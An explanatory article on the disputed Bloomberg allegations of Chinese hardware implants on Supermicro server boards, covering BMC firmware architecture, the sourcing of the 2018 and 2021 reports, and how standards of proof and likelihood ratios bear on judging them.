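# What would count as proof in disputed hardware implant allegations

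## What was alleged about Supermicro's server boards

A hardware implant is a physical part that someone adds to a device or alters, without the designer's approval, to gain covert access or control. The best-known allegation concerns Super Micro Computer Inc. (Supermicro), a company in San Jose, California, that sells servers and the circuit boards inside them. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had secretly added tiny chips to Supermicro boards during manufacture, and that Amazon and Apple had found them. A second, wider Bloomberg report followed in February 2021. The companies denied the story, and what happened is still disputed.

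The allegation mattered partly because of Supermicro's reach. *The Big Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2018) reported that by 2015 the company had more than 900 customers in 100 countries, and that contractors in China made nearly all of its boards. The alleged attack also appeared to be new. Lawfare's *Bloomberg's Groundbreaking Report on a Chinese Supply-Chain Attack* treated it as the first publicly documented case that its author knew of in which a foreign actor compromised hardware at the fabrication stage.

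### A server board in outline

A server is a computer that works for people elsewhere, usually from a rack in a data centre. Its main board is a sheet of layered fibreglass with copper tracks running through it and a great many parts soldered on top. Only a few of them bear on the allegation:

```
SPI flash ----X---- BMC ---- PCI Express ---- main processor ---- memory
(BMC firmware)       |                              |
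                network port                 SPI flash (BIOS)

X = where the alleged chip would sit
```

The main processor runs the operating system and the customer's programs. It first needs firmware, the low-level software that a device stores on its own chips and runs first when it powers on. The main processor's startup firmware is the BIOS (basic input-output system).

The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a second, much smaller computer on the same board. It lets administrators restart a server or reinstall its operating system over the network, even when the main processor is off, so they don't have to visit thousands of machines in a distant building. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, looked into the Supermicro model shown in Bloomberg's animation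 of the attack. Its BMC has a single 400 MHz core, about what a mobile phone had in the mid-2000s, and the firmware that Supermicro offered for download appeared to run Linux, a full operating system.

The BMC loads this firmware from an SPI flash memory chip, which it reads over a serial connection with four signal wires. Anyone who controls the data sent over those wires when the BMC starts up can determine what the BMC does.

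A corrupted BMC can give access to the rest of the server. Because the BMC can install an operating system, it can also interfere while one is starting and load further code over the network. Markettos noted that manufacturers had by then strengthened the defences around startup, but a corrupted BMC could wait until the server was running. The BMC also acts as a basic graphics card, so it is connected to PCI Express, the fast internal link between the main processor and its attached devices. Through that link it can potentially read and write large parts of main memory, which holds the data the server is working on, including passwords and encryption keys. It can send that data out over its network connection.

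Markettos found little to stop anyone from changing the BMC's firmware. The download was raw code of exactly 32 MiB, a common size for an SPI flash chip, which suggested to him that the factory writes it to the flash unchanged. OpenBMC, an open-source replacement, also seemed to install on the same controller without the controller checking for a digital signature.

### Added parts, altered code and the moment of tampering

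An attacker can compromise the BMC without changing the board's circuitry by using a firmware implant, which is malicious code in the low-level software on a device's chips. The alleged hardware implant would instead sit on the wires between the SPI flash and the BMC and change the firmware in transit. The BMC could then run altered firmware even if the copy in the flash was clean.

Readers of Markettos's post asked why an attacker would pay for a custom chip when a factory could just load malicious firmware. He answered that purchasers regularly update firmware, which would erase malicious code loaded at the factory, while a chip on the wires would survive the update and keep altering the new version, as long as that version did not differ too much from the old one. He thought the chip would take a good deal more work, because the attacker would have to modify both the board design and the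 robotic process that places the components, and would need completely custom packaging for the chip.

Bloomberg's pictures showed a six-pin part in a ceramic package of roughly 1 by 2 millimetres, the kind usually used for capacitors and other inconspicuous components. The animation placed it in a spare position that the board's designers had left for an alternative flash chip. Six pins would cover the four signal wires and two for power. A chip that small could probably make only limited changes to the data, but Markettos thought these might be enough to make the BMC fetch its operating system over the network from a machine the attacker controlled. That would work only if the BMC's startup program had the network option enabled, which he called a substantial "if". He also allowed that the animation might be only an artist's concept, in which case it is not evidence of where any real chip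 sat.

Robertson and Riley alleged seeding, which is tampering with a device during design or manufacture, before it ships. Interdiction is tampering with a device in transit to its buyer. US spy agencies favour interdiction, they wrote, citing documents leaked by the former National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden. Interdiction lets the attacker pick the victim, one parcel at a time. Seeding can reach many boards at once, but the attacker has to understand the product's design in depth, manipulate parts inside the factory and then get the doctored boards to the right customers. Robertson and Riley compared this last task to throwing a stick into the Yangtze upstream of Shanghai and making sure that it washes ashore in Seattle.

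### The October 2018 report

Robertson and Riley's account relies on 17 anonymous sources, and the companies dispute it. They report that in the first half of 2014, US intelligence officials told the White House that China's military was preparing to insert chips into Supermicro boards bound for American companies. The officials reportedly did not know which companies, and the FBI could do little until someone confirmed an attack.

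Around May 2015, Apple noticed odd network activity and firmware problems, and found suspicious chips in its Supermicro servers. It reported the incident to the FBI but did not give investigators access to its facilities or the hardware. One Apple insider said the company replaced all of its roughly 7,000 Supermicro servers within weeks. Apple denies removing any.

In 2015, Amazon was considering buying Elemental Technologies, a company in Portland, Oregon, that sold video-compression software on servers that Supermicro assembled. Amazon's cloud division hired an outside firm to check Elemental's security, and in late spring Elemental's staff sent several servers to Ontario, Canada, for testing. Robertson and Riley wrote that the testers found a microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that was not part of the original design. Amazon told the US authorities and, unlike Apple, gave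 them access to the hardware. One of the reporters' sources had seen a detailed report by the outside firm, and another had seen photographs and X-ray images in a later report by Amazon's own security team.

The chips were grey or off-white and looked like signal conditioning couplers, a common board component. They varied slightly in size with the board model, which suggested that the attackers had supplied different factories with different batches. Robertson and Riley gave two descriptions of what the chips did. In one, the chip altered instructions on their way to the main processor, by injecting code or changing their order. In the other, it was connected to the BMC, made the server contact other computers on the internet that held more complex code, and prepared the operating system to accept that code. The two descriptions fit together most easily if the chip acted on the main processor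 through the BMC, as Markettos supposed, but the reporters published no circuit diagram or code that would show whether it did.

Investigators then used intercepted communications, informants and phone tracking to trace the supply chain back to four subcontractors' factories that had built Supermicro boards for at least two years. Middlemen had approached plant managers there, sometimes claiming to represent Supermicro, and asked for changes to the board designs. They offered bribes first and, if those failed, threatened inspections that could shut the plant. Once a manager agreed, they arranged delivery of the chips. Investigators concluded that a unit of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, was behind the scheme. Robertson and Riley reported that one official put the number of affected companies at almost 30, including a major bank and several government contractors. That figure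 was based on an indirect count. The chips contacted outside computers for instructions, so American operatives could break into those computers and see which other companies' servers were contacting them.

The most elaborate find in the report was in Amazon's Beijing data centres, where the company's security team also discovered altered boards. Some had chips smaller than a sharpened pencil tip and thin enough to lie between the fibreglass layers. The team left the chips in place to avoid alerting the attackers, and over the following months it saw brief check-in messages but no attempt to take data. Amazon denies knowing of any such servers.

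Two more stories came out soon afterwards. On 9 October 2018 the Los Angeles Times (2018) carried a Bloomberg follow-up in which a named source, Yossi Appleboum of the security company Sepio Systems, described an implant in a Supermicro server's Ethernet connector, the socket for its network cable. He said his firm had found it while scanning data centres for a US telecommunications company that he could not name. Because this was a different part in a different place, confirming it would not confirm the rice-grain chips. The other story concerned altered firmware rather than an added part. Softpedia's *Update portal compromised, devices' firmware tampered with* summarised a Bloomberg report that attackers had breached Supermicro's online update portal in 2015 and that customers had downloaded network-card firmware containing malicious code. Facebook acknowledged that someone had told it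 of the manipulation in 2015, but denied using any servers with the altered firmware.

### The February 2021 report

More than two years later, the same reporters drew on interviews with more than 50 people and presented the chips as one episode in about a decade of Chinese tampering with Supermicro products (Robertson and Riley, 2021, *The Long Hack*).

In the earliest episode, in 2010, a Pentagon security team noticed unusual behaviour in Supermicro servers on its unclassified networks and found that thousands of them were sending data about themselves and their network to China. The cause was a two-part firmware implant in the BIOS. One part sat among the startup instructions, where an owner cannot easily erase or update it, and fetched the other from unused space on the BIOS chip. Both parts loaded into main memory each time the server started. Investigators found the same code in Supermicro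 servers made at different factories and at different times, and nothing like it in other makers' machines, so they inferred that somebody had introduced it during design. This would still be seeding, but at an earlier stage than the factory tampering described in the 2018 report, and probably by different people. In 2013, by this account, US leaders decided to keep the discovery secret and let the operation continue so that they could learn from it.

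Press summaries have confused the details of this episode. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, attributed the Pentagon's trouble to secret chips on the boards, whereas Robertson and Riley described altered code. The difference affects what an examiner should look for, because an X-ray of a Pentagon server would not have revealed altered code.

In 2014 Intel traced a breach of its network to Supermicro's update site. Shortly after receiving a firmware patch, one server had begun communicating with APT 17, a hacking group that Intel's investigators considered state-sponsored. The malware was in a ZIP file from the same site, not in the firmware itself. Intel found it on one server out of thousands, then on one more a few months later, and concluded that the attackers could target particular machines. Robertson and Riley described similar attacks through the update site on two companies outside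 the United States, in 2015 and 2018. They also described malicious code that an American contract manufacturer found in a BIOS update in 2018. In these cases the attackers reached servers that their owners had already installed, so they used neither seeding nor interdiction.

Robertson and Riley also returned to the hardware implants alleged in their 2018 report. Executives from ten companies and one municipal utility told the reporters that officials had warned them about added chips on Supermicro boards. Mukul Kumar, then chief security officer of the chip designer Altera, said on the record that he received such a warning at an unclassified briefing in 2015, and that FBI agents spoke of thousands of affected servers. Two former officials described a smaller problem, with small batches of altered boards discovered over time and no added chip in many Supermicro products. Mike Quinn, a security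 executive whom Air Force officials had briefed, said the chip "was blended into the trace on a multilayered board" (a trace is a copper track). The alleged implant has therefore been described in at least three forms, and a search for one could easily miss the others: a rice-grain part on the surface, something thinner inside the board, and an altered Ethernet connector.

Mike Janke, an investor who advised two security companies, added that both had examined tampered boards for the FBI in 2018 and confirmed the extra chips. If he is right, the government had specimens (boards or parts that someone alleges were tampered with and that are available for examination) as recently as that year.

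Companies have publicly acknowledged some of the software allegations. Intel confirmed that in 2014 it dealt with a problem in non-Intel software on two systems and lost no data, and Facebook's statement about 2015 also supports the software allegations. Supermicro told investors in May 2019 that intruders had entered its network between 2011 and 2018. The hardware allegations have no comparable acknowledgement. Robertson and Riley themselves wrote in 2021 that no customer had acknowledged finding malicious chips on Supermicro boards.

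Amazon, Apple and Supermicro disputed the 2018 account in statements published with Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack*. Several US agencies said that they had no evidence for it or could not corroborate it. Supermicro also rejected the 2021 report. Bloomberg stood by its story both times. As of December 2026, nobody has published a specimen of the alleged implant. Within two months of the first report, Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) counted the lack of even a photograph against the claim, and Daring Fireball's *The Talk Show* (2023) later made the same complaint about evidence.

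In an unrelated case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The company is not a defendant, and the charges do not involve tampering with the servers.

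## Splitting an allegation into claims that can be tested

The Supermicro story contains at least seven claims, and someone could prove several without settling the rest. When the 2021 report came out, Matt Tait, a cybersecurity fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, recommended identifying each specific claim in such articles and the sourcing for it. Michael Tsai's blog quotes his advice.

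The table below splits the 2018 report's allegation into claims that can be tested. A chain of custody is the record of who held a specimen from its discovery to its examination. A reference board is one that examiners know to match the approved design.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| An extra part existed | A specimen with a sound chain of custody, on which outside examiners find the part | For a named board, an examination of that same board that finds nothing added |
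| It was not in the approved design | Design files, parts list and change records for that exact model and revision, plus a reference board without the part | A change order, repair record or approved substitution that accounts for the part |
| It did something malicious | The part's internal circuit and code, and a repeatable demonstration that it alters firmware or opens a way in | Tests showing that the part does an ordinary job, or touches no signal worth changing |
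| Someone put it in at the factory | The same part on unopened boards from one batch, with altered production files or a plant manager's testimony | Factory images of that serial number without the part, or signs of later soldering |
| A particular state did it | Orders, payments or messages that tie named people to that state's service | Proof that somebody else commissioned the part |
| It reached particular companies | Serial numbers that match a company's purchase records, or the company's own network logs | Complete records showing that the company never owned a board from the affected batches |
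| The companies and the government knew | Authentic, dated test reports, photographs or case files | Full access to those files with no such record in them, and sworn testimony from the people named |

The claim that some board somewhere carried an extra chip is harder to refute than to prove, because however many clean boards investigators find, the bad one may be in another rack. Only a claim about a specific board, batch or company can be refuted outright, so an accuser who gives a serial number or a date risks being proved wrong. In a letter to Congress, Apple (2018) complained that it had repeatedly asked Bloomberg's reporters for details of the chips and received only vague secondhand accounts.

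Documents would help most with the claim about who knew. Robertson and Riley's sources described a contractor's report to Amazon and later X-ray images. *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) reports that Tait challenged Bloomberg to publish any documents it had, and said it otherwise should not have run the 2021 story. An authentic copy of the contractor's report would come close to proving that Amazon had received a warning, but it would be weaker evidence for the chip itself, since testers can misread a part.

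### From an odd part to a malicious one

Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer whom Bloomberg had consulted and quoted, went through the 2018 report source by source in *The Big Hack - Disconnecting the Dots*. He pointed out that manufacturers often revise and rework boards, so a chip that isn't in the original design may be a repair, a later revision or a counterfeit of an ordinary component. He recalled a public scare over claims that extra components in the network socket of the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, were a backdoor. They were the magnetic couplers and power circuitry that the socket needed.

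FitzPatrick then offered a guess about Amazon that he admitted was speculative. Perhaps Amazon found suspicious chips and told officials, who took them for spy chips, and later analysis showed they were counterfeits or bad rework. In that case, there was an extra or substituted part that departed from the approved design but did nothing malicious. He thought this would mean both the officials and Amazon had told the truth. His guess fits Amazon's denial less well than he thought. The statement by Amazon's cloud security chief, which Supermicro reprinted in 2018, ruled out any issue with "modified hardware", which would include a badly reworked board, as well as malicious chips.

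AppleInsider's *Security researcher cited in Bloomberg's China spy chip investigation casts doubt* reports that before publication, FitzPatrick asked Jordan Robertson, one of the Bloomberg reporters, whether the parts might be legitimate. Robertson conceded that the idea of the implant "sounded crazy" but said that many sources corroborated it. A Bloomberg spokesperson later added that sources with direct knowledge of the hardware had confirmed how the implant worked. This testimony addresses whether the parts were malicious, but it doesn't provide a circuit that others can test.

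The number of sources may not show which claim each one supports. In its defence, Bloomberg said that 17 sources "confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks" (Fortune, 2018). That statement would be accurate even if a few of them confirmed a chip and the others confirmed a meeting, an investigation or a cancelled contract. FitzPatrick noticed the same ambiguity in the statement that four of six officials had confirmed that Apple was a victim, and asked what it was a victim of.

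### Apple's infected driver and Intel's ZIP file

Two better-attested incidents often lend the chip story credibility that they can't supply.

In early 2016 Apple found a security problem in at least one Supermicro server and soon afterwards stopped buying from the company. The Information broke the story a year later, and MacRumors' *Apple Cut Ties With Supplier Super Micro Computer Over Server Security Concerns* (2017) summarised it. Tau Leng, a senior vice president at Supermicro, suggested that the problem was in firmware from Supermicro's private download site for customers. The firmware came from an outside maker of networking chips, which he would not name. When Supermicro asked for the version number, Apple gave an invalid one and then declined to say more. Unnamed sources thought that servers handling Siri requests and App Store searches might have been affected. Apple denied that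 it had received bad firmware or lost customer data.

After Bloomberg's 2018 report, Apple (2018) said publicly that in 2016 it had discovered an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in one of its labs, and that it had judged the infection accidental. A driver is software that the operating system loads to use a device, and is not firmware. Apple's two statements are therefore compatible, but they don't match Leng's account of what was infected.

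Apple's "best guess" was that Bloomberg had confused this incident with a hardware attack. The security company Kaspersky Lab found this "quite possible", as MacRumors (2018) reported. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Information had much of Bloomberg’s Apple story 19 mos. ago* (2018) reproduced a passage in which Leng said that Apple had blamed firmware it downloaded "to certain microchips" within the servers. The confusion could easily have arisen if someone repeated this without the word "firmware", which would make it a claim about bad microchips.

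This explanation remains a hypothesis, and there are objections to it. Robertson and Riley dated Apple's discovery to May 2015, months before the driver turned up, and three Apple insiders had spoken of chips on boards. FitzPatrick, who leaned towards a mix-up over firmware, admitted that the dates did not match perfectly. AppleInsider also reported that Apple's internal investigation had found no unrelated incident that could have led to the allegations, which is hard to reconcile with Apple's own best guess. Still, in every version of the 2016 incident, Apple had bad software on a server, and nobody who described it reported an added part, a corrupted factory or a Chinese officer.

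Intel's investigators named a culprit for the company's 2014 breach. If Bloomberg's account is right in every detail, the hacking group APT 17 used Supermicro's update site to reach Intel, a Supermicro customer, and Intel knew. That would establish who carried out the attack, whom it reached and who knew, but it would not prove a hardware implant, because the attack arrived in a ZIP file. Supermicro said in 2021 only that an Intel employee had once raised a question that Supermicro could not verify, and that it had long since retired the site.

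Reasonable people could disagree about whether the Intel breach makes the chip more likely. The breach suggests that Chinese hackers were interested in Supermicro's customers, which counts slightly in favour of the chip. But it also suggests that they had an easy way in, which gives them less reason to design a custom chip and bribe a factory. FitzPatrick had similarly told Robertson that an attacker could get the same result by remotely modifying the firmware of most BMCs.

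Prucková's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, an entry in an online toolkit on international cyber law, merges claims from three different episodes in Bloomberg's reporting. It lists a chip the size of a grain of rice as the method, stolen Pentagon data as a result, and APT 17 as the suspected actor "according to Intel", although Intel never attributed a chip to anyone.

Similarly, an executive whom the FBI briefed about added chips can confirm that the briefing took place. But as Pixel Envy's *Supermicrofragilisticexpialidocious* (2021) observed, a briefing about a possible problem does not establish that the problem exists as described.

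Disproving one claim in an allegation does not disprove the others. Apple said that Topsy, a search company it had bought, had used about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000. If so, Bloomberg's source was wrong about the number of servers, and readers should trust that source less, but one of the 2,000 could still have contained an implanted chip.

### Different standards of proof

People who argue over whether the story is "proved" often have different thresholds in mind. A civil court in the United States or England normally asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges avoid attaching a number to that standard, though legal scholars often discuss figures of 90% or more. Both kinds of court divide a case into separate claims, much as the table does. A prosecutor has to prove every element of the offence, and strong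 evidence for one does not make up for a gap in another.

US intelligence agencies express the probability of a judgment with words such as "likely" (55 to 80%) or "very likely" (80 to 95%). They separately assign a confidence level of low, moderate or high, based on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgment. An agency can therefore call something likely with low confidence, and a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. A reader who hears that investigators "concluded" that a Chinese military unit was responsible would need both the probability and the confidence level to know how strong the conclusion is.

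Officials also act on much less than proof. They briefed Mike Quinn, the executive who described a chip blended into a copper track, because his company might bid for Air Force contracts and they wanted no Supermicro equipment used in the work. Switching suppliers can make sense even if the risk that the equipment is compromised is only 5%. Outsiders can infer from the decision that someone in the Air Force was worried, but can infer little about how good the evidence was.

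Scientists ask for replication, meaning that other people get the same result using published methods. Replication can test claims about the part itself, because a second laboratory can examine the same specimen, or another board from the same batch, and look for the same behaviour. It is of little use for deciding who ordered the implant. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden tied the National Security Agency to interdiction, a link that laboratory tests of a circuit board could not have established.

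### Updating in odds

Simple arithmetic helps show why careful readers reach very different conclusions. Odds of 1 to 50 mean one chance in favour for every 50 against, or about 2%. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that at least one Supermicro board carried an added, malicious part start at 1 to 50. Suppose a report like Bloomberg's had a 10% chance of appearing if the claim was true and a 2% chance if it was false, a likelihood ratio of 5. Suppose denials as firm as those that followed had a 20% chance if the claim was true and an 80% chance if it was false, a ratio of 1/4. Finally, suppose independent examiners confirm a specimen, with a ratio of 1,000.

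```
Start                              1 to 50     2.0%
Report              x 5            1 to 10     9.1%
Denials             x 1/4          1 to 40     2.4%
Examined specimen   x 1,000        25 to 1     96%
```

The report and the denials almost cancel out, so the reader's odds barely change until somebody produces a board. The ratio of 1,000 is also generous, because it assumes that a false story would very rarely produce a convincing specimen. If a planted part or a mistake by the examiners is likely enough to lower the ratio to 100, the final odds fall to 5 to 2, a probability of 71%. A good chain of custody is valuable mostly because it prevents that drop.

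Changing only the starting odds gives this:

| Starting odds | After report and denials | After the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 (20%) | 250 to 1 (99.6%) |
| 1 to 50 | 1 to 40 (2.4%) | 25 to 1 (96%) |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 800 (0.12%) | 5 to 4 (56%) |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 8,000 (0.01%) | 1 to 8 (11%) |

Someone who thinks intelligence services tamper with factories fairly often might start near the top of the table, while someone struck by how many easier attacks exist might start two or three rows down. Both starting points are reasonable, and press reports alone won't make these two people agree.

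Readers also differ over the ratios. In *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, Bruce Schneier (2021), a security writer who had disbelieved the 2018 report, quoted Quinn's account and wrote "I seem to have been wrong." He added in the comments that he knew independently that the Defense Department took the threat seriously and was funding research into defences. That is evidence about the general danger, so it mainly supports a higher starting probability. Many of his readers were not persuaded. One, signing as Nicholas Weaver, said he would believe nothing these reporters wrote on security until other outlets confirmed it, which amounts to giving their new report a ratio of 1.

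The absence of a public specimen also has a ratio, which depends on the size of the alleged scheme. Michael Riley, the other reporter, said the day after the 2018 story appeared that physical evidence was "out there in the world" and that more details would be hard to contain. Gruber (2021) agreed, but concluded that the story was false because nothing had emerged. His inference is strong against a scheme involving thousands of boards. If such a scheme had a 5% chance of leaving no public specimen for years, the ratio is about 1/20. For a handful of boards that went straight into government custody, the chance might be 80% and the ratio 4/5, which is very weak evidence against the allegation.

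The inputs to this calculation are guesses, and the final figure of 2.4% is no more exact than they are. The ratios can be multiplied only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted, so five sources repeating one briefing must not count five times. "False" covers a hoax, a repair mistaken for an implant and a garbled story about firmware, and the same evidence would be more likely under some of these explanations than others. What a buyer should do at 2.4% also depends on how much a compromised server would harm him.

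The same evidence can also affect the odds of each claim differently. A specimen may multiply the odds that a malicious part existed by 1,000 but barely change the odds that China's army ordered it, if another country's intelligence service would have built the same thing. Uncertainty also accumulates across the claims. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were true, the whole story would have a 48% chance of being true.

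## Weighing reports that rest on unnamed sources

Giving Bloomberg's 2018 report a likelihood ratio of 5 leads to very different odds than giving it 1.5 or 50. The choice of ratio depends mostly on what each source saw firsthand and whether the sources got their information independently or from one another.

### The 17 sources of 2018

Robertson and Riley described 11 of their 17 sources by where they worked. Six were current or former senior national security officials, two were inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and three were senior insiders at Apple. They did not describe the other six this way, though some are presumably among the people the article calls "familiar with" various matters. The table sorts the main statements by how the speaker got the information. Some rows may describe the same person.

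| Source | What they told the reporters | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Six officials | Chips turned up and the government investigated; four of the six confirmed that Apple was a victim | Not stated |
| Two AWS insiders | How the attack played out at Elemental and Amazon | Not stated |
| Three Apple insiders | Apple found malicious chips in summer 2015 | Not stated |
| One person | What the chips on Elemental's servers looked like | Saw the outside contractor's report to Amazon |
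| Another person | The same | Saw photographs and X-rays in a later report by Amazon's security team |
| One person | Some chips in Beijing lay between the fibreglass layers | Saw pictures |
| One person | Investigators traced the chips to four factories | Received a briefing on the evidence |
| Two people | A Chinese military unit was responsible | Received briefings on the unit |

Robertson and Riley did not describe any of these people as having held an altered board. The two or three who came closest had seen a report or pictures, and the claim that an extra part existed rests largely on them. Bloomberg said in a statement to AppleInsider that its sources had "direct knowledge" of the hardware, which could mean an engineer who desoldered the chip or an official who read the file on it.

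The 17 sources did not necessarily all confirm a chip, since Bloomberg's wording also covers "other elements of the attacks". Some of the article's testimony is very indirect. An executive at a web-hosting company recalled only the message he took from his contact with officials, which was that nobody should trust Supermicro's hardware. Someone who attended a Pentagon briefing for technology executives in autumn 2015 said the officials never named the manufacturer, although at least some of the audience could tell which one they meant.

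The reporters did see internal documents on one point, the size of Apple's planned orders. In 2014 Apple planned to order more than 6,000 Supermicro servers for 17 locations, and another 4,000 for its data centres in North Carolina and Oregon. This is good evidence that Apple expected to be a large customer, but it has no bearing on whether the servers contained implanted chips.

Outsiders have tried to work out who the 17 were. FitzPatrick numbered the attributions as he read, counted 15 people, and assumed that the last two had supplied non-technical background. ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions* counted 16, or 18 with the two hardware experts Bloomberg quoted by name. FitzPatrick concluded that one or two people who had seen Amazon's reports had supplied "the entire meat of the story". He had to guess which anonymous person was which, so he may have merged several people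 into one. But Bloomberg's article does attribute some of its most striking details to only one source each, including the chips between the fibreglass layers and the removal of every Supermicro server at Apple.

He also found that the only link between the Apple and Amazon stories was the officials' statement that Apple was among the victims. Two companies separately finding the same part would be much better evidence than one, because two unconnected teams are unlikely to both mistake a repair for an implant in the same summer. If the Apple insiders were garbling a firmware problem, the hardware claim rests on the Amazon story alone.

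### Details that FitzPatrick had supplied

FitzPatrick's doubts began with his own part in the story. Robertson first spoke to him in 2017, shortly before FitzPatrick gave a talk on hardware implants at the DEF CON hacking conference. FitzPatrick explained how such devices work in theory, drawing on demonstration models he had shown at another conference the year before. He did not learn what the questions were for until September 2018.

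When he read the article, he recognised the technical details. He said on the podcast Risky Business, in a passage Gruber transcribed, that "100 percent of what I described was confirmed by sources". He added that either he had excellent foresight or something else was going on.

In September 2018 Robertson asked FitzPatrick what a "signal amplifier or coupler" looks like, and FitzPatrick sent a link to a very small one in a parts catalogue. According to AppleInsider, FitzPatrick told the podcast that the same coupler appeared in all of the article's pictures. Robertson had no photograph of the real chip, only descriptions from his sources. If FitzPatrick is right, the six pins and ceramic package that Markettos reasoned from belong to a catalogue part.

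FitzPatrick had also seen an early version of the paragraph on how the chip edited instructions on their way to the main processor. That version quoted him, mentioned no one familiar with the chips, and had technical flaws, which he pointed out. The published version attributed the description to "two people familiar with the chips' operation". He suspected that the sources had only approved wording that the reporters showed them.

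One innocent explanation is that an implant of this kind can work in only so many ways, so a competent expert's description should resemble a real implant. Bloomberg replied that FitzPatrick was not one of the 17 sources, and that its primary sources had described and elaborated on the mechanism as well as confirming it.

Whether the reporter or the source first described the implant makes a large difference. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a source who knows of a real implant would agree with a reporter's plausible description 95% of the time, and a source who has only heard rumours would agree 60% of the time. Agreement is then about 1.6 times as likely from a source who knows as from one who doesn't. If 50% of the knowledgeable sources but only 5% of the others could give the same description unprompted, the ratio for an unprompted description is 10. Without the reporters' notes,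 nobody outside Bloomberg can tell which ratio is closer to the right one for its sources.

### Appleboum and the Ethernet connector

Five days after Bloomberg's first story, Robertson and Riley (2018) cited a named source, Yossi Appleboum, in *New Evidence of Hacked Supermicro Hardware Found in U.S. Telecom*. They reported that he had given them documents and analysis of an implant found that August.

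Appleboum's account is closer to first-hand than anything in the earlier article. According to the Los Angeles Times version, his company's software detected that one Supermicro server appeared on the client's network as two devices, and all the traffic seemed to come from the same trusted machine. He went with the client's technicians to inspect it. The Ethernet connector had metal sides instead of the usual plastic, which he thought were meant to carry heat away from a hidden chip. Three experts who had analysed foreign implants for the US Defense Department told the reporters that the software's method of detecting the implant was sound.

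Those experts vouched for the method but did not confirm the find. The client removed the server, and Appleboum's firm never analysed the chip. The metal sides are poor evidence because, as FitzPatrick objected, metal on a network socket is ordinary magnetic shielding. The traffic records would be better evidence, but they are not public. Appleboum judged from his inspection that someone had altered the server at the factory, but he relied on contacts in Western intelligence for the factory's location, Guangzhou. A confidentiality agreement kept the client's name out of the story. AT&T and Verizon said they were unaffected, Sprint said it had no Supermicro equipment in its network, and T-Mobile did not reply. Appleboum also sells technology for finding implants, which gives him a commercial reason to think they are common.

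Appleboum was unhappy with how Bloomberg presented his findings. In ServeTheHome's *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro*, published the same day, he said that he had found similar tampering in equipment from several big American brands, and that he thought Supermicro was "innocent". He guessed that most tampering happens after manufacture, because a factory has a name and address that investigators can go back to. This doesn't quite contradict what he told Bloomberg about one particular server, but it makes him a poor witness for a plot centred on Supermicro's factories. At most, his account gives Bloomberg's first story some general support, as Axios' *Bloomberg* (2018) judged at the time.

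### The 2021 sources

Most of the people Robertson and Riley interviewed for the 2021 report again stayed anonymous. Fourteen were former law enforcement and intelligence officials who knew of the government's scrutiny of Supermicro products. The reporters cited three groups on the added chips: seven former officials briefed between 2014 and 2017, former chief information officers of four federal agencies who had taken part in Defense Department briefings, and the executives whom officials had warned. Nearly all of these people can testify that a briefing took place. Several of the executives complained that the warnings lacked the detail they needed to find a rogue chip.

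Seven people spoke on the record about Supermicro or the wider threat, and none claimed to have examined a board. Two former senior FBI officials, Jay Tabb and Frank Figliuzzi, declined to discuss specifics. Adrian Gardner, a former chief information officer of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, learned of the intelligence agencies' concerns before he left in 2013. By Bloomberg's chronology, the FBI did not find the added chips until 2014, so Gardner probably heard about something else.

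That leaves four named people for the chip itself:

| Witness | Who told him | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mukul Kumar, chip designer Altera | FBI agents | 2015 |
| Mike Quinn, security executive | Air Force officials | Not disclosed |
| Darren Mott, FBI | An FBI colleague | October 2018 |
| Mike Janke, investor | Two security firms that he advised | After they examined boards in 2018 |

Kumar said the agents told him of a chip "calling home" to China. But Altera didn't use Supermicro products, so he had none of his own to inspect. Janke comes closest to direct knowledge of a board, since he said the two firms shared details of their examination with him. He did not name the firms, and he said they are not allowed to speak publicly about the work.

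The reporters had again seen some documents, including parts of a report on the contract manufacturer's infected BIOS update.

### Tait's objection and the problem of shared briefings

Hackett reported that Tait thought the 2021 story was too big, and the refutations too blunt, for the story to rest on "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". Someone who examined a board has first-hand knowledge. An investigator who read the findings has it second-hand, an executive whom the investigator briefed has it third-hand, and the executive's colleague has it fourth-hand. A word such as "possible" or "firmware" can drop out at any step.

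Tait offered guesses about what had gone wrong. Michael Tsai's blog quotes him as saying that a source had misunderstood an FBI "defensive briefing", in which agents warn a possible target about a threat. In a passage Gruber quotes, he bet that the whole saga came from briefings on the 2016 firmware incident, distorted by "games of telephone". But Kumar placed his briefing in 2015, before Apple found its infected driver, so an earlier incident, such as Intel's in 2014, would fit better.

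It is also hard to believe that so many listeners misunderstood in the same way, especially since Kumar worked in security at a company that designed chips. A mistake by the briefers is easier to believe, because their listeners would all have repeated the same error.

Suppose that ten sources each have a likelihood ratio of 2. If they learned of the chip independently, the ratios multiply to 2^10, or 1,024, and starting odds of 1 to 50 become about 20 to 1 (95%). If all ten are repeating one briefing, their combined ratio is only about 2, and the odds rise to 1 to 25 (4%).

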